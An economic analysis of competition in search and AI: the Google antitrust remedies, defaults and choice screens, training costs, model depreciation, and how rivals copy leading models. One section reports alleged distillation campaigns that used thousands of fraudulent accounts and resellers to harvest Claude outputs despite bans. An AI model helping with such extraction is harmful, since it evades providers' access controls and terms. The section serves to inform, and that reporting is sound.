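People also may not have learned anything about Bing. They may just have formed a new habit, as they might after two weeks on any tolerable search engine. The simulated market shares are nearly the same under either explanation. The simulations leave out how Google would respond, for example by advertising to people who had tried Bing.

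The researchers have ties to both companies. Gentzkow has consulted for Google and belonged to a research group that Microsoft funds, and three of his co-authors previously worked for Microsoft. Allcott and Gentzkow have filed a brief in the Google appeals, and their co-author Tobias Salz signed a separate one with other economists. But the team published its plan for the main analysis before collecting the data, which limits how far anyone could have shaped the results afterwards.

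The finding still explains Google's $26.3 billion in default payments better than the simplest account from either side. Most people do choose Google when asked, as the company says, but partly because they have never used another search engine, and a default that lasts for years keeps them from trying one.

### Choice screens in Europe

The European Union has tested choice screens on a much larger scale. In 2018 the European Commission ruled that Google's Android contracts broke competition law, and Google responded by showing people a list of search engines when they set up a new Android phone. From 2020 it auctioned places on the list, so small engines had to bid to appear. After DuckDuckGo and others complained, Google made the places free in 2021 and lengthened the list. The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest technology platforms, brought in more choice screens in 2024.

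The EU's Android choice screen had only small effects on Google's share, according to a 2025 study of the remedies in Europe and Russia by Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, which Allcott and colleagues cite. The result was similar in the forced-choice group, probably because in both cases people chose Google over search engines they had never tried.

Russia's experience fits this explanation too. Yandex, which Russians already knew well, gained ground on Android after the 2017 settlement opened phones to rival engines. A choice screen seems to help a rival mainly when people already know it.

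### What the court ordered

Judge Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025 and issued the final order that December. It runs for six years, according to the lawyer Aldo Badini (2025), in *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) leaves Google free to pay for defaults but bars the conditions that made its contracts exclusive:

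- Google may not make a licence for the Play Store depend on a phone maker also preloading Search, Chrome, Google's voice assistant or its generative AI products.
- It may not pay phone makers or carriers to leave out a rival's search engine, browser or AI product.
- It may not tie a payment for one device or one search bar to another. Apple could sell Google the default in Safari on the iPhone and give a different company the default on the iPad, in private browsing or in Siri.
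- No default contract may last longer than a year.

These rules cover only devices in the United States. Judge Mehta sided with the Justice Department on the one-year limit. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) describes yearly renegotiation as a chance for AI companies in particular to compete for the best placements.

Google must also help its competitors directly. It has to give them a one-time list of the pages in its search index, with each page's address, the dates when Google first saw and last visited it, and a spam score. Competitors still have to fetch the pages themselves. Google can keep its algorithms secret, but it must share, at least twice, the user data behind two of its ranking systems, RankEmbed and Glue. RankEmbed is the system that needed far less data than its predecessors, and Glue draws on records of what people searched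 for and how they reacted to the results.

For five years, competitors can also buy Google's search results and text ads on terms as good as those Google gives its existing customers. In the first year they may use Google's results for at most 40% of their American queries, and the limit then falls so that they have to build their own engines. AI companies qualify for the data and the results if they meet security standards and plan to compete with Google in search. But the queries must come from human users and can't be "synthetic". A chatbot often writes several searches for each question, so this condition could matter a great deal to AI companies.

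The Justice Department asked for a ban on all payments for defaults. Judge Mehta refused, although he accepted that a ban could stimulate competition and that without one Apple and others would have good reason to stay with Google because it can pay more. He thought the loss of money might hurt phone makers, carriers and browser companies, though he could not say with any certainty that it would. He was also counting on well-funded AI companies to compete, and said he would reconsider a ban if competition did not recover.

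The field experiment gives some reason to doubt that the court's order will change ordinary search much. Shorter, less restrictive contracts expose people to another engine only if a rival wins a default, and Google can still outbid every rival. Sharing data improves rival engines, but most people will never open them. The order may matter more for AI products, where habits are newer and the other bidders are richer.

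Google and the Justice Department are still arguing about how to carry out the judge's order. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google complained to the trial court that the government's proposals go beyond the order.

### The appeals

Google argues that a contract cannot be exclusive if it lets the other company deal with rivals, as its contracts with browser companies did. It also argues that the judge defined the market too narrowly by leaving out specialised sites such as Expedia, and that he never established a strong enough link between the contracts and the monopoly to justify making Google share data. It objects to letting AI companies benefit from the remedies.

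The Department of Justice relies mainly on the same appeals court's 2001 decision against Microsoft, which had used contracts with computer makers and internet providers to shut out Netscape's browser. The court treated those contracts as exclusive even though they left Netscape other ways to reach users. The Department also points out that Google is defending only its contracts with browser companies, and argues that the Android contracts alone would be enough to uphold the verdict.

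In its own appeal, which is about the payments, the government argues that a judge must first work out what would restore competition, and may weigh the harm to other companies only when choosing between remedies that would all restore it. It argues that Judge Mehta weighed that harm first and never decided whether competition could recover without a payment ban. It also warns that the opening created by AI may close while Google spends its monopoly profits on defaults.

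The appeals court had not heard oral argument by December 5, 2026, four days before the earliest date that the two sides had requested.

### ChatGPT without a default, Gemini with many

ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users without being the preset choice on any major phone or browser. The closest it came was an optional link from Siri, which Apple added in December 2024, when OpenAI was already reporting 300 million weekly users. People heard about ChatGPT, went to its website or downloaded the app, and came back.

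Google announced a billion monthly users for Gemini in August 2026, days after OpenAI announced a billion weekly users for ChatGPT. The Chinese journalist 赵, in *追平OpenAI！Gemini月活用户突破10亿，为谷歌史上增速最快产品*, notes that OpenAI had reached that number in July and declined to give a monthly figure. A monthly count includes people who open an app once and don't return, so ChatGPT was still the larger service. Gemini seemed to be growing faster, though, from 750 million monthly users in February to 950 million in late July.

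Gemini's growth in those months is good evidence that distribution matters, because Google did not have the best model. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users* reported in August that Google had still not released the flagship model it had promised for June, while rivals had released stronger models, especially for programming. Gemini gained 250 million users anyway. Quality could still have played a part, because someone who wants help with a recipe may not notice which company has the best programming model.

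Only a little over 100 million of Gemini's users were on Apple's devices, so 赵 infers that most were on Android. But Android runs on more than three billion devices, so most Android users still did not use Gemini in a given month. Being the default search engine gets Google about 95% of searches on American phones, but its position on Android has not yet given Gemini a similar share.

Other companies have had strong distribution and weaker results. Microsoft put its assistant, Copilot, on the Windows taskbar and gave it a key on new keyboards. In October 2025 Microsoft counted 150 million monthly users across all its Copilot products, while ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. Copilot ran largely on the same OpenAI models as ChatGPT, so model quality can't explain much of the difference.

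Meta went further and built its assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, and by May 2025 it reported a billion monthly users. But according to Google estimates that Judge Mehta cited, Meta's assistant got only about one query a day for every five monthly users, while ChatGPT got more than two a day for each of its roughly 500 million weekly users. Counting monthly rather than weekly users doesn't explain a tenfold gap. Distribution got many people to try Meta's assistant, but most of them hardly used it.

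### Newer deals for AI

Users can change a default, but Google offers no way to permanently turn off the AI Overviews that appear above its search results. These summaries let Google answer a question before the user thinks of opening a chatbot. It is unclear whether they keep people from leaving. Cue testified in May 2025 that searches in Safari had fallen the month before for the first time in more than twenty years, and he blamed AI. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices.

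Under the agreement that Apple and Google announced in January 2026, Apple will build its own models on top of Gemini and use them for Siri and other features over several years. The assistant keeps Apple's name and runs on Apple's devices and servers. Apple reportedly pays Google about $1 billion a year, and Google gets neither the users nor their conversations. In their search deal, Google pays Apple about $20 billion a year and gets users who know they are using Google, along with a record of their searches. The new agreement keeps a rival developer out of Siri for now, but Apple controls the default and could later switch to another model without most people noticing.

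Samsung's arrangement is closer to the search contracts. On the Galaxy phones it launched in January 2025, holding down the side button opened Gemini instead of Samsung's own assistant, Bixby. In April 2025, a Google executive testified that Google was paying Samsung monthly for each device, under a contract of at least two years. Under the final judgment, new American contracts of this kind can last only a year and cannot keep other assistants off the phone. Samsung's 2026 Galaxy phones also came with an assistant from Perplexity, an AI search company. Samsung planned to have Gemini-powered features on 800 million devices by the end of 2026.

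AI companies have also tried to build their own routes to users. Perplexity released a browser called Comet in July 2025, and OpenAI released one called Atlas that October. OpenAI had already agreed to pay about $6.5 billion for io, a startup led by the former Apple designer Jony Ive, to make devices. While the Justice Department was asking the court to make Google sell Chrome, OpenAI's Nick Turley testified that his company would be interested in buying it, and Perplexity offered $34.5 billion. These companies evidently think the phone or browser matters, though they may mostly want a place where an AI agent can click buttons and fill in forms.

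### Whether defaults will bind for assistants

So far, defaults seem to affect people's choice of AI assistant less than their choice of search engine. Most people search from whatever search bar is already on the screen, while ChatGPT's users open an app or a website because they want ChatGPT in particular. Once the app is on the phone, it is about as easy to open as the default assistant.

The experiment with Bing suggests another reason. Google's default in search was so effective partly because people had a low opinion of alternatives they had never tried. ChatGPT was the first assistant that most people used and is still the best known, so a phone that opens Gemini does not keep its owner from finding out about ChatGPT. If anything, the default helped Google by getting people to try Gemini. Smaller assistants are in Bing's position. Many people have never used Claude, and a choice screen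 would probably help it about as little as Europe's helped DuckDuckGo.

The same design could test this directly. Researchers could pay ChatGPT users $10 to make Gemini their main assistant for two weeks, then have them choose again and count how many keep Gemini. They could also change which assistant a phone's side button opens and see whether people change it back. User counts can't separate the effects of quality and promotion, because Google improved its models and promoted them at the same time.

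Control over distribution may matter more as assistants start to do more than answer questions. An assistant that books a table or replies to a message needs access to the user's calendar, contacts and screen, and the maker of the phone's operating system decides which assistants get it. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to spell out how Google must give competing AI services the same access to Android that Gemini has. Users can change their default search engine in the settings, but they can't give ChatGPT a permission that the phone doesn't offer. If assistants come to depend on that access, Apple and Google could gain more control over which ones people use than Google ever had over search.

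## Whether training costs leave room for several developers

A developer that never earns back the cost of its models eventually stops making them, so this cost limits how many developers a market can support. Korinek and Vipra expected economies of scale to concentrate the AI market but could not say whether costs or profits would grow faster. Company accounts and market data from the two years since they wrote give a partial answer.

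### How many firms a market can support

Economists usually start from a model of free entry. Customers spend a total of S on the product, all firms have the same production costs, and each firm pays F to enter. Each then decides how much to sell, knowing that extra sales push the price down. With n equal firms, the profit margin settles at 1/n of the price, which is half the price with two firms and a tenth with ten. Each firm has revenue of S/n, so it has S/n² left to pay for entry.

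New firms keep arriving until S/n² has fallen to F, which happens when n = √(S/F).

| | Revenue S | Entry cost F | Firms | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 400 | 25 | 4 | 25% |
| Only revenue quadruples | 1,600 | 25 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Revenue and entry cost both quadruple | 1,600 | 100 | 4 | 25% |

Initially, four firms earn 400/16 = 25 each, just enough to recover their costs. A fifth would reduce each firm's earnings to 400/25 = 16, so it stays out. Quadrupling revenue only doubles the number of firms, because each new firm lowers the others' margins as well as taking a share of the revenue.

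How many developers the market can support depends on how hard they compete. In an all-out price war, margins disappear once there are two firms, so only one could recover its entry cost. If customers prefer different products and margins stay at 50% however many firms enter, the market in the first row has room for eight. Differences between models could therefore matter as much as the cost of training.

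### When firms raise the cost of entry themselves

In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton asked what happens when F grows with the market. A salt company needs a plant of a certain size, which costs no more in a large country than in a small one, so large countries have room for more salt companies. A frozen food company can also win customers by advertising. The larger the market, the more a campaign brings in, so each company spends more and its rivals have to do the same or shrink. Sutton called costs like advertising sunk, because a firm can't get them back if it leaves, and endogenous, because the firms' own choices determine them.

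In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), John Sutton compared twenty food and drink industries in six large economies. Industries that advertised little were generally less concentrated in larger markets, while those that advertised heavily stayed concentrated even in the largest.

Spending on quality can have the same effect as advertising. In one version of Sutton's model, a product of quality u costs u^γ to develop, and buyers pick whatever gives them the most quality for the price. The number of firms then settles where:

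n + 1/n = 2 + γ/2

S does not appear in this formula, because firms spend any extra revenue on raising quality to outdo each other. γ measures how quickly cost rises with quality. At γ = 4.5, doubling quality multiplies its cost by about 23, and the market supports four firms whether its revenue is $10 billion or $10 trillion. At γ = 1, it supports two.

When costs rise steeply with quality, there is room for more firms because outspending a rival gains a firm little. In Goldstein and Salib's example, where performance rises with the tenth root of computing, γ would be 10 and there would be room for six firms. But u stands for what buyers value, and a small gain on a test may be worth a lot to them if it lets a model finish a job without supervision. γ would then be lower, and fewer firms would survive.

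The theory applies to AI only if buyers strongly reward quality, and many seem to. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from nearly every developer. It estimates that a capability advantage of one standard deviation multiplies a model's share of use by about fifteen at the same price. A developer selling to these buyers has a strong reason to match its rivals' spending.

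### What a frontier model costs

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the final training run for a frontier model had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027. Grogan collects estimates for OpenAI's models: $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4–5 million for GPT-3 in 2020, $60–100 million for GPT-4 in 2023 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in 2025. These figures are rough, and *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) puts GPT-4.5 at $340 million.

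Growth in training costs seems to have slowed since. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database up to July 2026. That run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4, which means the highest cost doubled about every year. In April 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2025 or 2026. The chart could miss expensive runs, since outsiders have to estimate what a model cost.

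Grogan points out that OpenAI used less computing to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 and still got a better model. He concludes that frontier capability no longer needs huge spending on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. That may be true, but developers spend most of their research money on other work. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about $5 billion of computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of it went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research.

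In the free-entry model, the fixed cost F is therefore closer to a developer's whole research budget than to the cost of one training run. A follower that learns which of the leader's experiments worked can skip many experiments itself, so its F may be much smaller.

### What the leading developers earn and owe

The best accounts come from Anthropic, which filed for a stock market listing in October 2026. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports the figures from the company's amended filing of November 2.

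| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts. It also recorded a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations to charity, which the adjusted margin excludes along with employees' pay in shares. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it came from the rising value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million, so competition was costing Anthropic some money, but much less than an all-out price war would have.

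In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the original filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had by then raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Customers paid for much of the research along the way, so the net cost of reaching the frontier was roughly $10 billion. Microsoft spent almost ten times as much on search over two decades.

A company starting now would face a much larger bill. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The amended filing lists $895.4 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total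 excludes another $150–175 billion of expected computing payments.

Some of the contracts run for a year and others for as long as twenty. If Anthropic paid the $895 billion evenly over ten years, it would owe about $90 billion a year, compared with current revenue of about $68 billion. It can afford the commitments if revenue keeps growing quickly, but they are dangerous if growth stalls. They also make computing much closer to a sunk cost, whereas a developer could otherwise buy it as customers arrive.

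Anthropic can recover some of that cost if other companies want the capacity. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for computing through 2029. SpaceX, which develops competing models, can therefore earn money from its chips when its own models do not need them.

Less is public about OpenAI. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* reports a loss of $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, though that figure, like Anthropic's net loss, includes a large accounting charge. OpenAI's adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of running its models, fell from 40% to 33% that year. Epoch AI concluded that running GPT-5 probably earned a decent gross margin, but that OpenAI's operating margin was close to zero after marketing and staff costs, even before counting research.

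The free-entry model offers a rough way to interpret these accounts. In the model, each firm has revenue of S/n and development costs of S/n², so it spends 1/n of its revenue on development. A market where each firm spends a quarter of its revenue on development therefore has room for four firms, and a market where each spends half has room for two. Anthropic's computing bill was almost half of its revenue in the second quarter and nearly 60% in the third, but that includes the cost of serving customers. The calculation also assumes a settled market, while AI developers are spending based on revenue they expect in a few years.

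Growth rates may be a better guide. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, and Zhang and colleagues use revenue growth of about 4.5-fold and threefold. These rates are close to the last row of the free-entry table, where revenue and costs grow together and the number of firms stays the same. Revenue and costs grow at similar rates partly because serving more customers takes more computing. But in the latest year Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew much faster, from $1.4 billion to $17 billion.

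Concentration fell while training costs rose. By Du's estimate, the HHI for selling access to models dropped from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same HHI, which rose from about two to almost five. Du calls the 2026 market "moderately concentrated" based on the older cut-offs, but 2,086 counts as highly concentrated under the 2023 guidelines. The fall is consistent with Sutton's theory, which predicts that concentration will stop falling at some level. Three to five large developers is a plausible level.

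### How fast a model loses its value

A developer whose model kept earning for ten years could go that long without paying to train another. Zhang and colleagues measured how long models last by tracking 358 versions from 41 developers on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026. A version's parameters never change after release, so a fall in its share can't come from wear.

Counting from four weeks after launch, to give customers time to adopt each version, the median frontier version had lost half of its share of revenue on the marketplace after twelve weeks and 96% after a year. Newer versions from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share in the main estimate. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how closely customers treat one company's models as substitutes. Price changes accounted for almost none of the loss.

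The fall was smaller in dollars because the market was growing. The median version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start, while the marketplace's total revenue had grown twelvefold. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' revenue, the version's revenue would have fallen 67–78%.

Zhang and colleagues also calculate how much revenue a version needs to break even. They assume that development costs $1 billion, the developer keeps 60% of revenue after serving costs, and the market grows about 2.7-fold a year. With later income discounted at 10% a year, the version brings in a total of about 0.53 times its annualized revenue four weeks after launch. To break even, that annualized revenue must be 1/(0.6 × 0.53), or about $3.1 billion. A leading developer can easily earn this for one training run. A newcomer would need billions of dollars in annualized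 revenue within a month of launch, or investors willing to wait for later models to make money.

However, a developer carries its data, methods and experience from one version to the next. Zhang and colleagues found that when a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading companies, that lead in capability shrinks by 40–50% over the following year. This knowledge therefore also loses value quickly, but far more slowly than any single model. The developer's extra revenue showed no measurable decline within a year, because customers moved on to its later versions. In early 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of the marketplace's paid revenue, but it lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of its successor's release.

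A developer that stopped releasing models would lose market share quickly. In the model that Zhang and colleagues fitted to the data, its share shrinks at a yearly rate of θ(1 − s)g, where θ is how strongly buyers respond to capability, s is the developer's share and g is the yearly improvement in rival models. For a developer with 27% of the market, the rate is 2.74 × 0.73 × 1.03, or about 2.1. After a year at that rate, it would keep about an eighth (e^−2.1) of its original share. F is therefore closer to an annual cost than a one-off cost.

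OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers who picked a marketplace that makes switching easy, and about half of its classified use is programming, where models lose share fastest. A frontier model's share of programming halves in nine weeks, while its share of role-play takes 29 weeks to halve and its share of translation did not fall. Large companies with their own contracts don't appear in the data and probably switch models more slowly. Even if a model's share took three times as long to halve among those companies, it would still halve in about nine months.

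Models' short lives also make developers' finances look worse than they would under ordinary accounting. If OpenAI and Anthropic had written off their 2025 research computing over several years, as is usual for software, their revenue after the cost of running the models would have covered that year's share. At the faster rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, revenue fell short at both companies, though OpenAI's would have been enough if the cost of serving non-paying users were left out. Investors covered the shortfall, and the number of developers depends partly on how long they continue to do so.

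### Why search was different

Search was also expensive to run, but running costs probably did not keep Google's rivals out, since Microsoft paid those costs and matched Google's quality on desktop computers. A challenger still had to reach users, and Google's payments for default placement were several times its other search costs.

Those payments grew with the market, as Sutton's advertising budgets did. Google gave its partners a share of advertising revenue, so a rival had to match larger payments as that revenue rose.

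AI developers spend most of their money on computing, and much of that goes into improving the product. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing, well above what Google paid in 2021 to be the default search engine, and several companies still spend on this scale. One reason is that a good model brings in revenue directly, whereas a better search engine earned its owner little because most people never opened it.

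A lead in AI also lasts for less time than a lead in search. Google's contracts ran for several years and people kept their search habits even longer, so rivals had few chances to get in. In AI, rivals get another chance with every new generation of models, as long as they have kept up their own research. But a developer that skips a generation loses the revenue that would have paid for the next one.

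Kshirsagar expects Google to carry its search monopoly into AI and thinks that scale favours the same few companies in both markets. In 2025 he argued that only firms with large cloud businesses or search revenue could keep paying to train and serve models. He cited Inflection AI and Stability AI as startups that failed without such a partner. Anthropic's accounts partly support his argument, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all investing in the company and supply its computing. But its customers pay it $17 billion a quarter, and it has enough cash to lease its own data centres. No independent search company ever had comparable resources.

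### Whether a lead in AI research feeds itself

Korinek and Vipra described a research loop in which the leading developer uses its best model, released or not, to build the next one faster than its rivals can. The logic is the same as in Prüfer and Schottmüller's theory of user data, where the leading firm pays less for its next improvement.

Anthropic has published the clearest figures on how much its models help. According to SmarterX, Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its software, and the company's engineers now produce roughly eight times as much as before. Its research speeds up by less than that because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes a fraction c of a project's time and becomes k times as fast, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − c) + c/k) times as fast. With k = 8, a project that is 30% coding finishes about 1.4 times as fast, and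 one that is 90% coding finishes 4.7 times as fast. Researchers also have to wait for experiments to run, and these used far more of OpenAI's computing in 2024 than the final training runs did.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that today's agents can run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It treats the full loop, in which agents build and train their successors, as something that has not happened yet, and dates it "20XX?". Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as saying that closing this loop is the core of the business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Lawyers list many possible risks in such filings because investors can sue over those a company left out, so the warning is better evidence of what Anthropic is trying to do than of whether it will work.

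The figures on how quickly leads shrink allow a rough test of whether a leader's advantage helps it pull further ahead. Let D be the leader's advantage, k the rate at which that advantage grows by speeding up the leader's research, and c the rate at which rivals close the gap by copying or by making the same discoveries. The lead then changes by about (k − c)D a year. Zhang and colleagues measured k − c at about −0.5 to −0.7, so rivals were closing the gap faster than any contribution from AI-assisted research was widening it.

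That result covers the period up to late 2026, and for much of that time models did far less of the research than they do now. No one outside the companies has measured k on its own. A runaway lead would require k to overtake c, and there is no public evidence yet that it has.

Public data could also miss the change when it comes. Zhang and colleagues compare released models, so a developer that kept its best model for its own researchers could be widening its real lead while its measured lead shrank. It would give up what customers would have paid for that model, which at the leading companies is now billions of dollars a month. Every developer therefore has a reason to release its best model, unless it believes the model is worth more used internally than sold.

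## How fast rivals can copy a leading model

When a developer sells access to its best model, rivals can train their own models on its answers, and some of them then publish the parameters for anyone to use. By December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best model on sale. Google's competitors in search also copied from it, but they won hardly any of its users.

### How distillation works

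Suppose a developer wants its model to get better at repairing software. Engineers call the stronger model it learns from the teacher, and the developer's own model the student. Distillation then takes five steps:

1. The developer writes thousands of repair tasks, or has a model write them.
2. It sends each task to the teacher and saves the whole reply, including any commands the teacher ran.
3. It throws out the replies that didn't work, for example because the repaired program still fails its tests.
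4. It trains the student to predict the saved replies token by token, just as the student earlier learned to predict web pages.
5. It tests the student on new repair tasks.

In distillation, the teacher model does the job that OpenAI's contractors did for InstructGPT, much faster and more cheaply. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that developers routinely distil their own models into smaller versions.

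A teacher model can also provide grades or reasoning instead of answers to imitate. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, and a developer can use such grades as the reward in reinforcement learning. Other prompts asked Claude to write the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which gives a student model worked steps to learn from.

Facts, tone and the solutions to short problems carry over well, but long tasks are harder to copy. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga explains that the student sees only situations the teacher got into. After its first mistake, the student is somewhere the teacher never went, and no example shows it how to recover. If the student leaves the teacher's path with probability ε at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in T steps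 is:

1 − (1 − ε)^T

With ε at 1%, the chance is about 10% over ten steps, 63% over a hundred and 99% over five hundred.

This overstates the problem somewhat, because there is usually more than one way to repair a program and leaving the teacher's path isn't always a failure. One known remedy, which the computer scientists Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed in 2011, is to let the student act and then have the teacher choose an action for each situation the student reached. This requires continued access to the teacher. The student can also learn to recover through its own reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore probably gives a follower a head start but still leaves it with a lot of training to do.

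Developers can hide the material that is most useful for copying a model. Reasoning models work through long chains of intermediate steps, and many developers show only a summary of them. Ordinary customers lose little, since they mainly want the answer.

### Bans, accusations and defences

OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic also doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. These bans rest mainly on contract, because American copyright protects only works with a human author. A contract binds only those who agreed to it, so someone who buys saved conversations from a third party may not be bound. Martindale (2026) suggests in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that harvesting outputs directly from a model may be simple enough to stop,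 but that the trade in saved conversations is much harder to control.

In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. The companies allegedly used resellers that spread the traffic over thousands of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. Anthropic also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

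Collecting answers on this scale costs far less than training a frontier model. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million of them would cost $800,000 at Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million output tokens.

The alleged campaigns grew during 2026. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest one yet, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times. In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in an advisory, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). That month, Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and more than 23 million to Moonshot. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports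 that OpenAI then accused Moonshot as well.

China's Ministry of Commerce called the US distillation claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, quote its view that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry is right about the technique, but Anthropic objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific researchers, but outsiders can't check this. The company has also used the accusations to argue for limits on chip exports to China.

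No one has shown how much the copied answers improved Chinese models. The most suggestive evidence comes from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). He evidently thought distillation would help, but his decision doesn't show how much.

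In October 2026, Anthropic said early results showed that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90–99%, EconoTimes reports. If the safeguards hold and distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, Chinese models should fall further behind over the next year or so.

### What open weights do to price

Only the developer and its chosen partners can sell a closed model. Once a developer publishes the weights, any company with enough chips can sell the same model, if the licence allows it. Suppose a host rents a server for $24 an hour and the server produces 10 million tokens in that hour. Its running cost is $2.40 per million tokens. Hosts selling the same model will undercut one another until the price is close to that. Unlike the hosts, the developer has a training cost to recover, but it still has to match their price or offer something extra.

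DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 in January 2025, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. R1 was also cheap to run because it used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as the typical model to finish the same tests. According to Taboga, running a full set of these tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with Sol, and $712 with GLM-5.2, a somewhat weaker Chinese open-weight model. K3 also produced tokens at about half Sol's speed. Open weights bring a model's price down to the cost of running it, which can still be high.

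Cheap open models compete with closed ones only on tasks that both can do. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that costs fall by a very large amount once an open model can handle a task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. A closed developer can therefore charge a premium for its newest model's new abilities for only a short time.

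### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with the Progress Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. The lag is the time from the first day a closed model on sale had scored at least as high as an open model to the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Days behind on that day |
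|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

The best open model's lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, when it was still the best open model. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo 323, compared with 368 for the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

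These five releases show no clear trend. In *Prediction*, Dborin had extrapolated the closing gap to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index and finds that the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average lag over several months is usually longer than the lag on the day a strong open model is released. In October, Barry applied the same approach to Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6–7 months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public at the time.

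These figures probably make open models look better than they are in practice. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by 4–6 months on the public ones but by 8–10 months on those with private questions. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or by accident, and distillation makes this easier because they can train on the teacher model's answers to similar questions. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert also judges closed models to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores.

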